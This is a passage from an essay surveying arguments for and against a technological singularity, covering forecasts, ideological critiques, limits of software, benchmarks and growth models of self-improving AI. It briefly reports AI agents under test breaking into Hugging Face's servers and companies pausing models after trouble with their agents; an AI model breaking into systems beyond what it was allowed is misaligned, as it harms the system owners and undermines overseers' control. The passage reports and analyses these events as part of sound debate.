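If progress runs at three-quarters of the forecast speed, the forecast is late but far from fantasy. However, the grades cover the easier part of the forecast, because most of the measures were already rising when the team wrote and it had to predict how fast they would continue to rise. The singularity depends on machines taking over AI research and sharply speeding up progress, which no score for 2025 can test. A sceptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) takes the opposite view, predicting that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. AI agents under test have since got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that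 hosts AI models, so whether the first prediction holds already depends on what counts as scary.

### An event that has to happen only once

Failed forecasts of human-level AI, however many there are, don't by themselves show whether it will arrive later or never. If it arrives in 2060, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as it would have if human-level AI were never going to arrive.

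Failed predictions of a singularity do not, by themselves, show that one will never happen. If a doctor tells a seventy-year-old man every year that he has a year to live, the doctor may be wrong twenty times in a row, but the man would be unwise to conclude that he is immortal. The analogy is limited because the man knows about death from other people, while nobody has ever seen a singularity. Inventors of perpetual motion machines have an equally long record of broken promises, and such machines are impossible, but people know that from physics and would know it even if only one inventor had ever tried.

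A run of failures does support some caution about dates. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for someone who knows only that a thing has failed to happen n times in a row: the chance that it will also fail to happen the next m times is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research began. If each year counts as one failure, the chance of another twenty years without human-level AI is 71/91, or about 78 per cent, and the chance that it arrives in that time is about 22 per cent. The chance that it arrives in the next year is 1 in 72, and the chance that it arrives by 2100 is about even.

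These numbers deserve little confidence. The rule treats 2026 as if it were 1956, though researchers now have vastly more money and computing power, and a different starting year would change the results. But the numbers do follow from the argument from failure when no other evidence is considered. That argument gives good reason to doubt that machines will match human abilities next year, but little reason to doubt that they will this century. It also concerns only the first of the four premises, since a machine could match human abilities without improving itself ever faster or taking power.

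Besides, several of the old forecasts came true late. Simon's chess champion is one of them.

### Religion, ideology and profit

Other critics ask why people believe in the singularity. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had rebuilt Jewish and Christian hopes that this world will end and a perfect one will replace it, with new bodies for those who enter. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the wish to build general AI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker describes a creed of endless growth and escape from death, which he thinks suits the billionaires who hold it.

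These may be accurate accounts of why some people believe. Whether they count against the belief depends on whether it rests on someone's word or on independent evidence. A roofer who says that a house needs a new roof will earn money if the owner believes him. That is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound, so the owner still needs to have it inspected. If the roofer says the same at every house, his opinion is no evidence either way. A motive can remove the evidential value of someone's word, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke, and it has no bearing on independent evidence such as a photograph of broken tiles.

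Predictors' motives are a reason to doubt claims that people accept on authority, but it is a fallacy to use them to dismiss reasons that anyone can check. Many of the predicted dates can be doubted on these grounds, because Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number of forecasters offered little beyond their own feeling. Good's argument that a machine able to design machines could design a better one may be wrong, but readers can examine every step of it without knowing what Good hoped for. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, points out that the phrase "artificial intelligence" began in a funding proposal of 1955. That is a reason to distrust the phrase, but the programs would do the same things under another name. Believers in the singularity are also not the only people with hopes, since most people would like to think that they will stay in charge.

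Armstrong and Sotala tested one version of the religious explanation, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This is evidence against that version, but weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general, since someone who hopes to live forever should be happy with any date before they die.

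*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay by James O'Sullivan in the magazine *Noema*, gives the fullest statement of the commercial version. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI companies profit from the story that superintelligence is inevitable. He says the usual forecast of five to twenty years is near enough to justify huge investment but far enough away to put accountability aside. He also argues that governments focus on imaginary machines and neglect warehouse workers whose movements software already dictates.

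His point about dates fits the cluster in the old predictions fairly well. It fits *AI 2027* badly, because its team named dates within three years and then published grades of its own predictions. He says the question that matters is who benefits from the belief that superintelligence will arrive, and he doesn't claim to show that it won't. He even gives a reason to think the prediction is more likely to come true: it attracts money and researchers, leaving less of both for other kinds of AI.

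### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then endorsed the essay. Samrat X and Sharma conclude that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may still kill everyone.

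A more suspicious column on the technology site ITWeb says the companies first asked for money because AI would cure every disease, and now cite its dangers as another reason to ask for money. If the warnings were only advertising, one would not expect the companies to hold back their own products, since businesses do not usually advertise that way. Yet OpenAI paused training of its most capable models within weeks and, according to press reports, shelved a release planned for October.

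This is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, but it is limited. An industry-wide slowdown may suit the leading companies by keeping their rivals behind. OpenAI's delays also followed trouble with its own agents, which suggests that the company feared what its present systems might do, and perhaps the legal consequences. A company can hold back a model for those reasons without believing in an intelligence explosion.

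Some people who give warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his job. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. Turing and Good wrote long before there was an AI company to invest in, so profit may explain why the idea has spread but not where it came from. Having no shares in a company removes one reason to discount a person's forecasts, but it does not make them accurate, as Good's mistaken dates show.

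Even people with strong prior commitments can turn out to be right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he once thought acquaintances were making a bad bet by building their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He now thinks the bet succeeded beyond anything he could have imagined. His examples are people who became prominent, and those who bet on something else and lost are easier to forget. But anyone who dismissed the group for its ideology would have made the same mistake he did.

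O'Sullivan's argument is strongest against the word "inevitable". Nobody's interests affect whether a machine can design a better one, but whether companies keep trying to build it depends largely on what executives, investors and governments decide. An executive who calls it inevitable is therefore partly describing his own plans. O'Sullivan puts it more bluntly, saying that when technology leaders claim nobody can stop progress, they mean that nobody can stop them. The four who backed a slowdown in September 2026 treated the pace as something they could change.

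## Whether software can overtake the human mind

Other critics of the singularity dispute the first premise of the argument, that machines will match human abilities. They make three claims, which people often confuse. The first is that machines cannot think, because nothing in them understands or experiences anything. The second is that machines cannot match human performance, whether or not they think. The third is that comparing machines with minds is a mistake, because they are different in kind.

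Only the claim about performance contradicts the premise. Like Searle's objection about consciousness, the other two leave open how well a machine can do a person's work.

### Faster computers, worse programs

Kurzweil and Moravec based their forecasts largely on the growth of computing power. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, accepted this growth. The computing speed available for a given price doubled about every year and a half, so after thirty years and twenty doublings, computers would be about a million times faster. But people would still have to write the software to make them intelligent, and Lanier saw no sign that they could.

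His example was indexing the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990, this took about an hour. Ten years later, he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

Part of the explanation is that work often grows faster than the size of the problem. A program that compares every file with every other makes 4,950 comparisons for a hundred files and 499,500 for a thousand. Ten times the files means about a hundred times the work, so a computer ten times as fast still takes about ten times as long. Components also improve at different rates, and Lanier's hard disk had grown faster than the computer's ability to read it. This probably explains the laptop better, because the work of indexing grows roughly in proportion to the number of files.

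Software is also brittle. It "breaks before it bends", as Lanier put it, so one small mistake can crash a large program. He developed the point in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006). A small change in an animal's genes usually has little or no effect, which lets evolution improve the animal gradually, whereas a small change in a program too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything. Programmers therefore leave old code alone and build on top of it, and the more they build, the harder it becomes to change. For example, some influential computer scientists once opposed the idea of the computer file, but every major system adopted it, and Lanier thought physicists were more likely to give up the photon than programmers were to give up the file.

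Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to get around this with a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples. It might run on an old operating system, grow with the hardware, and one day understand enough to rewrite that system. Lanier replied that in every known case, a layer that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

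Lanier concluded that tiny robots, if they came, would run old software, evolve as slowly as nature does, or depend on people. In each case humans would be in control, "for better or for worse". Bohemian's interview *Jaron Lanier* reports him as saying that code will never keep up with processing power. In his essay, he says only that he sees no evidence that faster hardware can overcome software's problems without intellectual achievements that nobody has foreseen. In 2006 he granted that even a very rapid takeoff would become possible if somebody got rid of software's brittleness.

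Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one misses the trend. His example was biochemists in 1985, who thought a plan to transcribe the human genome in fifteen years was absurd because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. A ten-thousandfold increase takes only a little more than thirteen doublings. Kurzweil also denied that software had got worse. In 1985, $5,000 bought speech-recognition software that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought a program that knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes.

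His own figures, though, strongly support Lanier's point. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. At those rates, after thirty years programmers are 32 times as productive, and a dollar buys about a billion times as much processing power.

Kurzweil's better argument was that nobody needs to write intelligence line by line. In his own field, pattern recognition, he used neural networks and other self-organising methods, which could become more complex without becoming more brittle. He estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genome can do this because it specifies how the brain grows and learns rather than the finished wiring. He expected researchers to work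 out the methods of several hundred brain regions and copy them in software by about 2030.

Lanier was right about self-organising methods but, so far, wrong about where they would come from. Engineers built today's leading systems by training very large neural networks on text, pictures and computer code, without first learning in detail how the brain works. These networks typically run on Linux, the operating system he complained about, and they write software of every kind. So a fast-changing layer changed far more than he thought possible. The programs they write are as brittle as anyone else's, but the networks themselves tolerate errors and will usually give a sensible answer to a question with half its words misspelled.

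### The waiter and the soup

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, attacked AI research long before Lanier did. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to assess its AI programme, which Herbert Simon led with Allen Newell. In his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus concluded that Simon and Newell had solved some specific problems but were on entirely the wrong track if they hoped to simulate human intelligence.

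Dreyfus argued that most intelligent behaviour is skill exercised without deliberation. A waiter carrying soup, for example, sees a child push back her chair and shifts his weight before he has thought about it. In his view, people acquire such skills by having bodies and living among other people, and a skilled person sees at once what matters in a situation. A computer has neither a body nor this familiarity with the world, so its programmers have to supply facts and rules. They then need more rules to determine which facts matter when, and others to choose among those rules, with no obvious place to stop. This is a form of the frame problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can respond to whatever happens to be relevant.

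Programmers can avoid the problem by limiting a program to a small, closed part of the world. A chess program, for example, needs no rule for deciding whether the colour of the table matters. But Dreyfus argued that nobody can close off the whole world in this way. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* describes this as the lack of a "frame of all frames" and concludes that more knowledge or computing power will not enable a robot to respond to every situation. A New York Review of Books review of Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* says he rejects the principle that a complex problem is just a larger version of a simple one.

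The AI researcher Seymour Papert harshly criticized Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how a program might do something as a reason to believe that none could. He also found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess entirely muddled. Machines did later play chess well, so Papert was right at least about chess.

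The endless regress of rules is a problem for programs that follow written rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished these programs, which relied on logic, from the rival tradition of imitating neurons, which relied on statistics and learning. Today's language models belong to the rival tradition. They learn what tends to be relevant from an enormous number of examples instead of being given a list. They follow the drift of a conversation well without bodies, so a body is evidently not necessary for that, though it may still be necessary for physical tasks such as carrying soup. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, thinks the old argument is also a problem for a newer theory, that the mind works by constantly predicting what its senses will tell it.

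### Whether anyone can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a stronger claim than Dreyfus, because they think the obstacle is mathematical. They first applied it to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human dialogue, and that no such machine can exist because dialogue cannot be modeled mathematically. They wrote that people's conversations vary without limit, so there could never be enough examples to train a machine on. The paper appeared three years before ChatGPT, when the best-known talking machines were Siri and Alexa.

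In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith extended the argument from conversation to the whole mind.

1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. A computer can reproduce that work only if it runs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour well enough.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

Conclusion: no computer will ever equal human intelligence.

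They call a system complex when its parts, the functions of those parts, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings all change. Weather, stock markets and people are examples. A watch is complicated but not complex, because it always has the same parts and they always do the same things.

Landgrebe and Smith's latest restatement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rests the third premise on the idea that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so a long record is a good guide. They illustrate how this can fail with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. If four players start with £100 each, and each gets a different one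 of the four possible sequences of two rounds, they end with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. In the long run almost every player loses about 5 per cent a round, because a win and a loss together multiply the player's money by 0.9, which is about 0.949 per round.

They think machine learning runs into a similar difficulty. Engineers train a program on examples and measure how often it errs. The measured error rate predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the examples. Human life keeps producing new kinds of case, so excellent results in training do not guarantee that a program will do well in the world.

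That much is right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can probably manage in Lagos, even though nothing guarantees it.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the related objection that Landgrebe and Smith ask for models as reliable as a mathematical proof for systems such as self-driving cars, although people don't drive that reliably either. A car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers is good enough. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematics fail. To prove that artificial general intelligence is impossible, they would also have to rule out kinds that nobody has invented.

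The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. People's best tools for dealing with a hurricane are imperfect computer models, not intuition. If rough models are enough for people, they may be enough for machines. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation. But they are strict materialists, so by their own account a material object does this, presumably without containing a complete mathematical model of the world.

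Another version of the argument is that nobody can model the brain itself. Defenders of AI sometimes answer that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good reply to a plan to copy a brain particle by particle. But Simon points out that copying one particular mind is different from building something of the same general kind. Forecasters cannot predict the square mile where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore, yet they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, a machine as intelligent as people need not copy any particular person's mind.

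### Print, markets and language models

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues argue, without using the word "impossible", that people have put the models in the wrong category.

A language model estimates which words are likely to follow which, based on an enormous body of text that people wrote. Those who expect humans to keep control therefore see it as a summary of what people have written, which, like any summary, leaves things out. Societies already depend on such summaries. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and an election result similarly condenses voters' opinions. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers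 who rated the model's answers.

An intelligent agent, by contrast, perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds a picture of it, revises that picture when the evidence changes, and forms new goals. Farrell and his colleagues say that large models don't do this and won't do it with more data and computing power. They conclude that the models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. People mistake them for minds because they like to explain big impersonal things through characters, and chatbots are "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

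None of this implies that machines will never match people. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have an agent's abilities, since brains have them, but they judged the systems of 2025 to be very far from having them. It also doesn't mean the models are harmless. Print helped bring about the French Revolution, and central banks that watched a few simple indicators missed the housing problems that led to the 2008 crash.

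Comparing large models to prices is useful because it draws attention to who owns the models and who supplied the text. It works less well as a description of what engineers have since built, which includes agents that act in ways prices do not. In a blog post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved, but noted that even Sam Altman was playing down talk of general intelligence. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Cosma Shalizi still maintained that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

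### The tests of 2026

Landgrebe and Smith distrust the test scores that AI companies publish, with some reason. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored above 70 per cent on this test but only about 23 per cent on a newer one that draws partly on private code, though its problems are also harder.

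Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but correct solutions to many of the flawed problems were rejected, which makes a model look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test of ability is not evidence that the ability is missing.

They also predict that machines will fail if testers keep problems out of the training data and continue to renew them, because, they say, machines cannot cope with material they have not met. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and the testers withhold some of the games. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent, which fit the sceptics' prediction. But in September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*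 (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent.

That comparison is like for like because the foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's model. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model keeps in view. With a different harness that used features OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The higher score fairly measures what the whole system can do, but some of the credit belongs to the people who designed those features.

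Even the lower figure is strong evidence against the prediction. It is also evidence against the view that large models are very far from building a picture of an unfamiliar world and revising it, since the games require both. Dreyfus could still have argued that a game on a small grid, with a handful of possible moves, is a restricted part of the world, even if nobody tells the player what the restrictions are.

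In mathematics, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5 per cent when that tier appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later corrected the tier and cut it from 50 problems to 43. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set. Memorised answers are harder to rule out here, because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. Still, if models were only reciting answers, they probably would not have scored so low in 2025.

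In 2026 one engineer used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to new foundations in eleven days. The program had 535,496 lines, so the work went at nearly 49,000 lines a day. Under Lanier's argument, brittleness and lock-in should have made this kind of job ruinously slow. But a port is easier than most large projects in one respect, because the old program shows what the new one should do. An engineer was also in charge throughout, which fits Lanier's picture of machines that depend on people, though not his planet of helpdesks, where maintaining software takes up almost everyone's working life. Code written this fast also still needs checking. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for outages at Amazon in March 2026, though they grant that language models are very effective programmers when people review their work carefully.

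The claim that machines cannot match human performance has failed in several specific areas where its defenders applied it, including chess and games that the machine has never seen. But machines have not been shown to match people at everything they do. Scores in mathematics or programming are not evidence that a machine can nurse a patient or mend a roof, and 62.7 per cent is well below what people achieve.

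Test scores are not evidence for or against the claim that machines cannot think. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that machines will never have a will or consciousness because nobody can model these mathematically. They could say the same of a machine with full marks on every test. People could also still call such a machine a cultural technology, but the name does not limit what it can do.

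An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can do AI research, even if it can't do physical tasks. That research consists mostly of mathematics, programming and deciding which experiment to run next. Machines are now very good at mathematics and programming. Their ability to choose experiments is harder to test, because nobody has a set of correct choices to compare theirs with.

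## Whether self-improving machines would improve ever faster

If machines become able to carry out AI research, whether progress speeds up will depend on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the supply of machine researchers grows. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the second premise of the singularity argument is that progress will speed up. But each improvement might take the machines longer than the one before, and progress would then slow down even with machines doing all the work.

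### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is linear if a quantity gains the same amount in every period. Something that starts at 1 and gains 1 a year reaches 11 after ten years. Growth is exponential if the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period, so something that doubles every year goes from 1 to 1,024 in ten years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years, and at exactly two years the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach it, since something will stop the formula from applying first.

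Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if it doubled every two years. Most people who describe an intelligence explosion therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

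### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic forecast in the journal *Science*. They calculated that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years, and a simple formula fitted them well: divide 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday. (They raised the number of years to the power 0.99, which makes little difference.)

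They reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming whatever would otherwise limit it, and the growth rate rises with the population. An intelligence explosion has the same structure, with intelligence in place of population.

For 1960 the formula gives a world population of 2.8 billion, when the actual figure was about 3 billion. For 1993, halfway to doomsday, it gives 5.5 billion, which was almost exactly right. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than many demographic projections. It later overshot badly, giving nearly 11 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion people, and 205 billion for 1 January 2026, when there were a little over 8 billion.

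The predicted doomsday passed without incident. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster picked the date as a joke because it was his own birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The forecast failed because the population had grown for reasons that could not last. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies were keeping more children alive, and that parents were not simply choosing to have more. Once fewer children died, families became smaller, which Malthus had not foreseen either. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*,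 says the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a timeless law.

Von Foerster probably didn't believe his own forecast. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population back. He and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population that might work by taxing large families. They thought the birth rate had to fall by about half, and it has since done so, largely without a peoplo-stat.

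Thorstad uses the case to warn against assuming that rapid growth will continue. The warning is fair, but a sceptic in 1960 who relied on growth slowing down would have waited more than thirty years, while the population almost doubled, before the formula clearly failed. If machine intelligence grew a thousandfold along a hyperbola and then levelled off, people might already have lost control by the time the sceptics were proved right about the formula.

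### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. So if people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and after 73 such steps the machines are a thousand times as intelligent as people.

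The thesis does not specify how long a step takes. If each one takes a year, the thousandfold increase takes 73 years and the growth is only exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, shows that however large each improvement is, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

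The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which self-improving machines improve ever faster. His researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve. If they need two years to double the computers' speed, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and the speed reaches infinity after four years. In practice, training a new model or making a new chip takes some minimum time. The Forethought paper therefore calls it plausible that growth would speed up while machines replaced people in the research, settle into exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off.

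As evidence for his thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing produced the computer and the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that it concerns design ability, not intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but designed no such machines. It seems doubtful that there were many such people, but even a few would be enough to make his point.

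In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom split the problem into two quantities. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Once machines design themselves, optimization power grows with their intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, stays constant, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, and growth is hyperbolic. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel out and growth is only linear.

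Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might well fall. He asked readers to imagine that a system had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months, roughly as computers had, while people put a constant amount of effort into improving it. Each year's effort would then produce a larger gain than the last. Thorstad replied that the effort put into improving computers rose enormously, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

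Bostrom also listed ways a machine might improve quickly, such as absorbing the whole Library of Congress, moving to better hardware, or benefiting from one clever idea in software. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but sees no reason why they would produce superintelligence, and he thinks the third merely restates the hope of an intelligence explosion. Companies have since trained models on enormous collections of text, and the models have learned a great deal from it, but gradually, over several generations.

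### Fishing in a pond

Thorstad makes five objections of his own: such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can slow the whole process, resources and the laws of physics set limits, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

It is reasonable to demand evidence, but accelerating growth is less extraordinary than it sounds. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. But acceleration that continues while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, and predicting it requires a great deal of evidence.

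Thorstad explains the objection that ideas get harder to find by comparing research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, but later ones take hours or days. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one.

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured the same decline in the productivity of research on computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but only because companies put far more people and money into research. The productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold over the period, halving roughly every ten years. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not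 from whoever is working on it.

He is probably right, but the example supports his opponents' case more than he acknowledges. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold over those 43 years, while the research needed to keep up the pace grew only eighteen-fold. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the supply of research would have grown far faster than the amount needed. Chips can't do research, and making them also takes factories and equipment. But falling research productivity rules out an explosion only if research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

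### How long each doubling takes

Economists make this comparison with a number called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Here "capability" usually means efficiency, so a thousandfold increase lets the same computers run a thousand times as many AI researchers, though not necessarily cleverer ones. For Moore's law the equivalent of r is about 5, because the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled about four times.

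If AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of computers, and doubling their capability doubles the research they do each month, then the value of r determines whether progress speeds up.

1. By the definition of r, each doubling of capability requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
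3. The systems now do research twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 0.5, for example, cumulative research has to quadruple for each doubling. Going from 1 unit to 4 takes 3 new units, and going from 4 to 16 takes 12. The second step is four times as much work, but the researchers are twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

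| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The model leaves out the possibilities that r will fall as ideas run out and that people may still have to do part of the work. It also leaves out the computing power that research needs for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers about whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, depending on how it models the experiments.

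Researchers can estimate r only indirectly, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1 because the two appear to grow at about the same rate. They use an estimate that the efficiency of AI software triples every year, meaning that training a model to a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. They also estimate that the staff and chips devoted to research roughly triple each year.

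This value is very uncertain. The other published estimates they list of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. The published evidence is therefore compatible with both progress that soon peters out and progress that keeps accelerating.

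According to Cunningham and colleagues, earlier studies of software by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI agree that if the research workforce stays the same size, past discoveries do not speed up new ones enough for progress to accelerate. An explosion would need AI systems to enlarge the workforce as they improve, as they do in the model.

### Time horizons and other yardsticks

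Thorstad objects that even exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In 2024 he wrote that opponents who dislike these measures are welcome to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, but that they had so far supplied no plausible ones.

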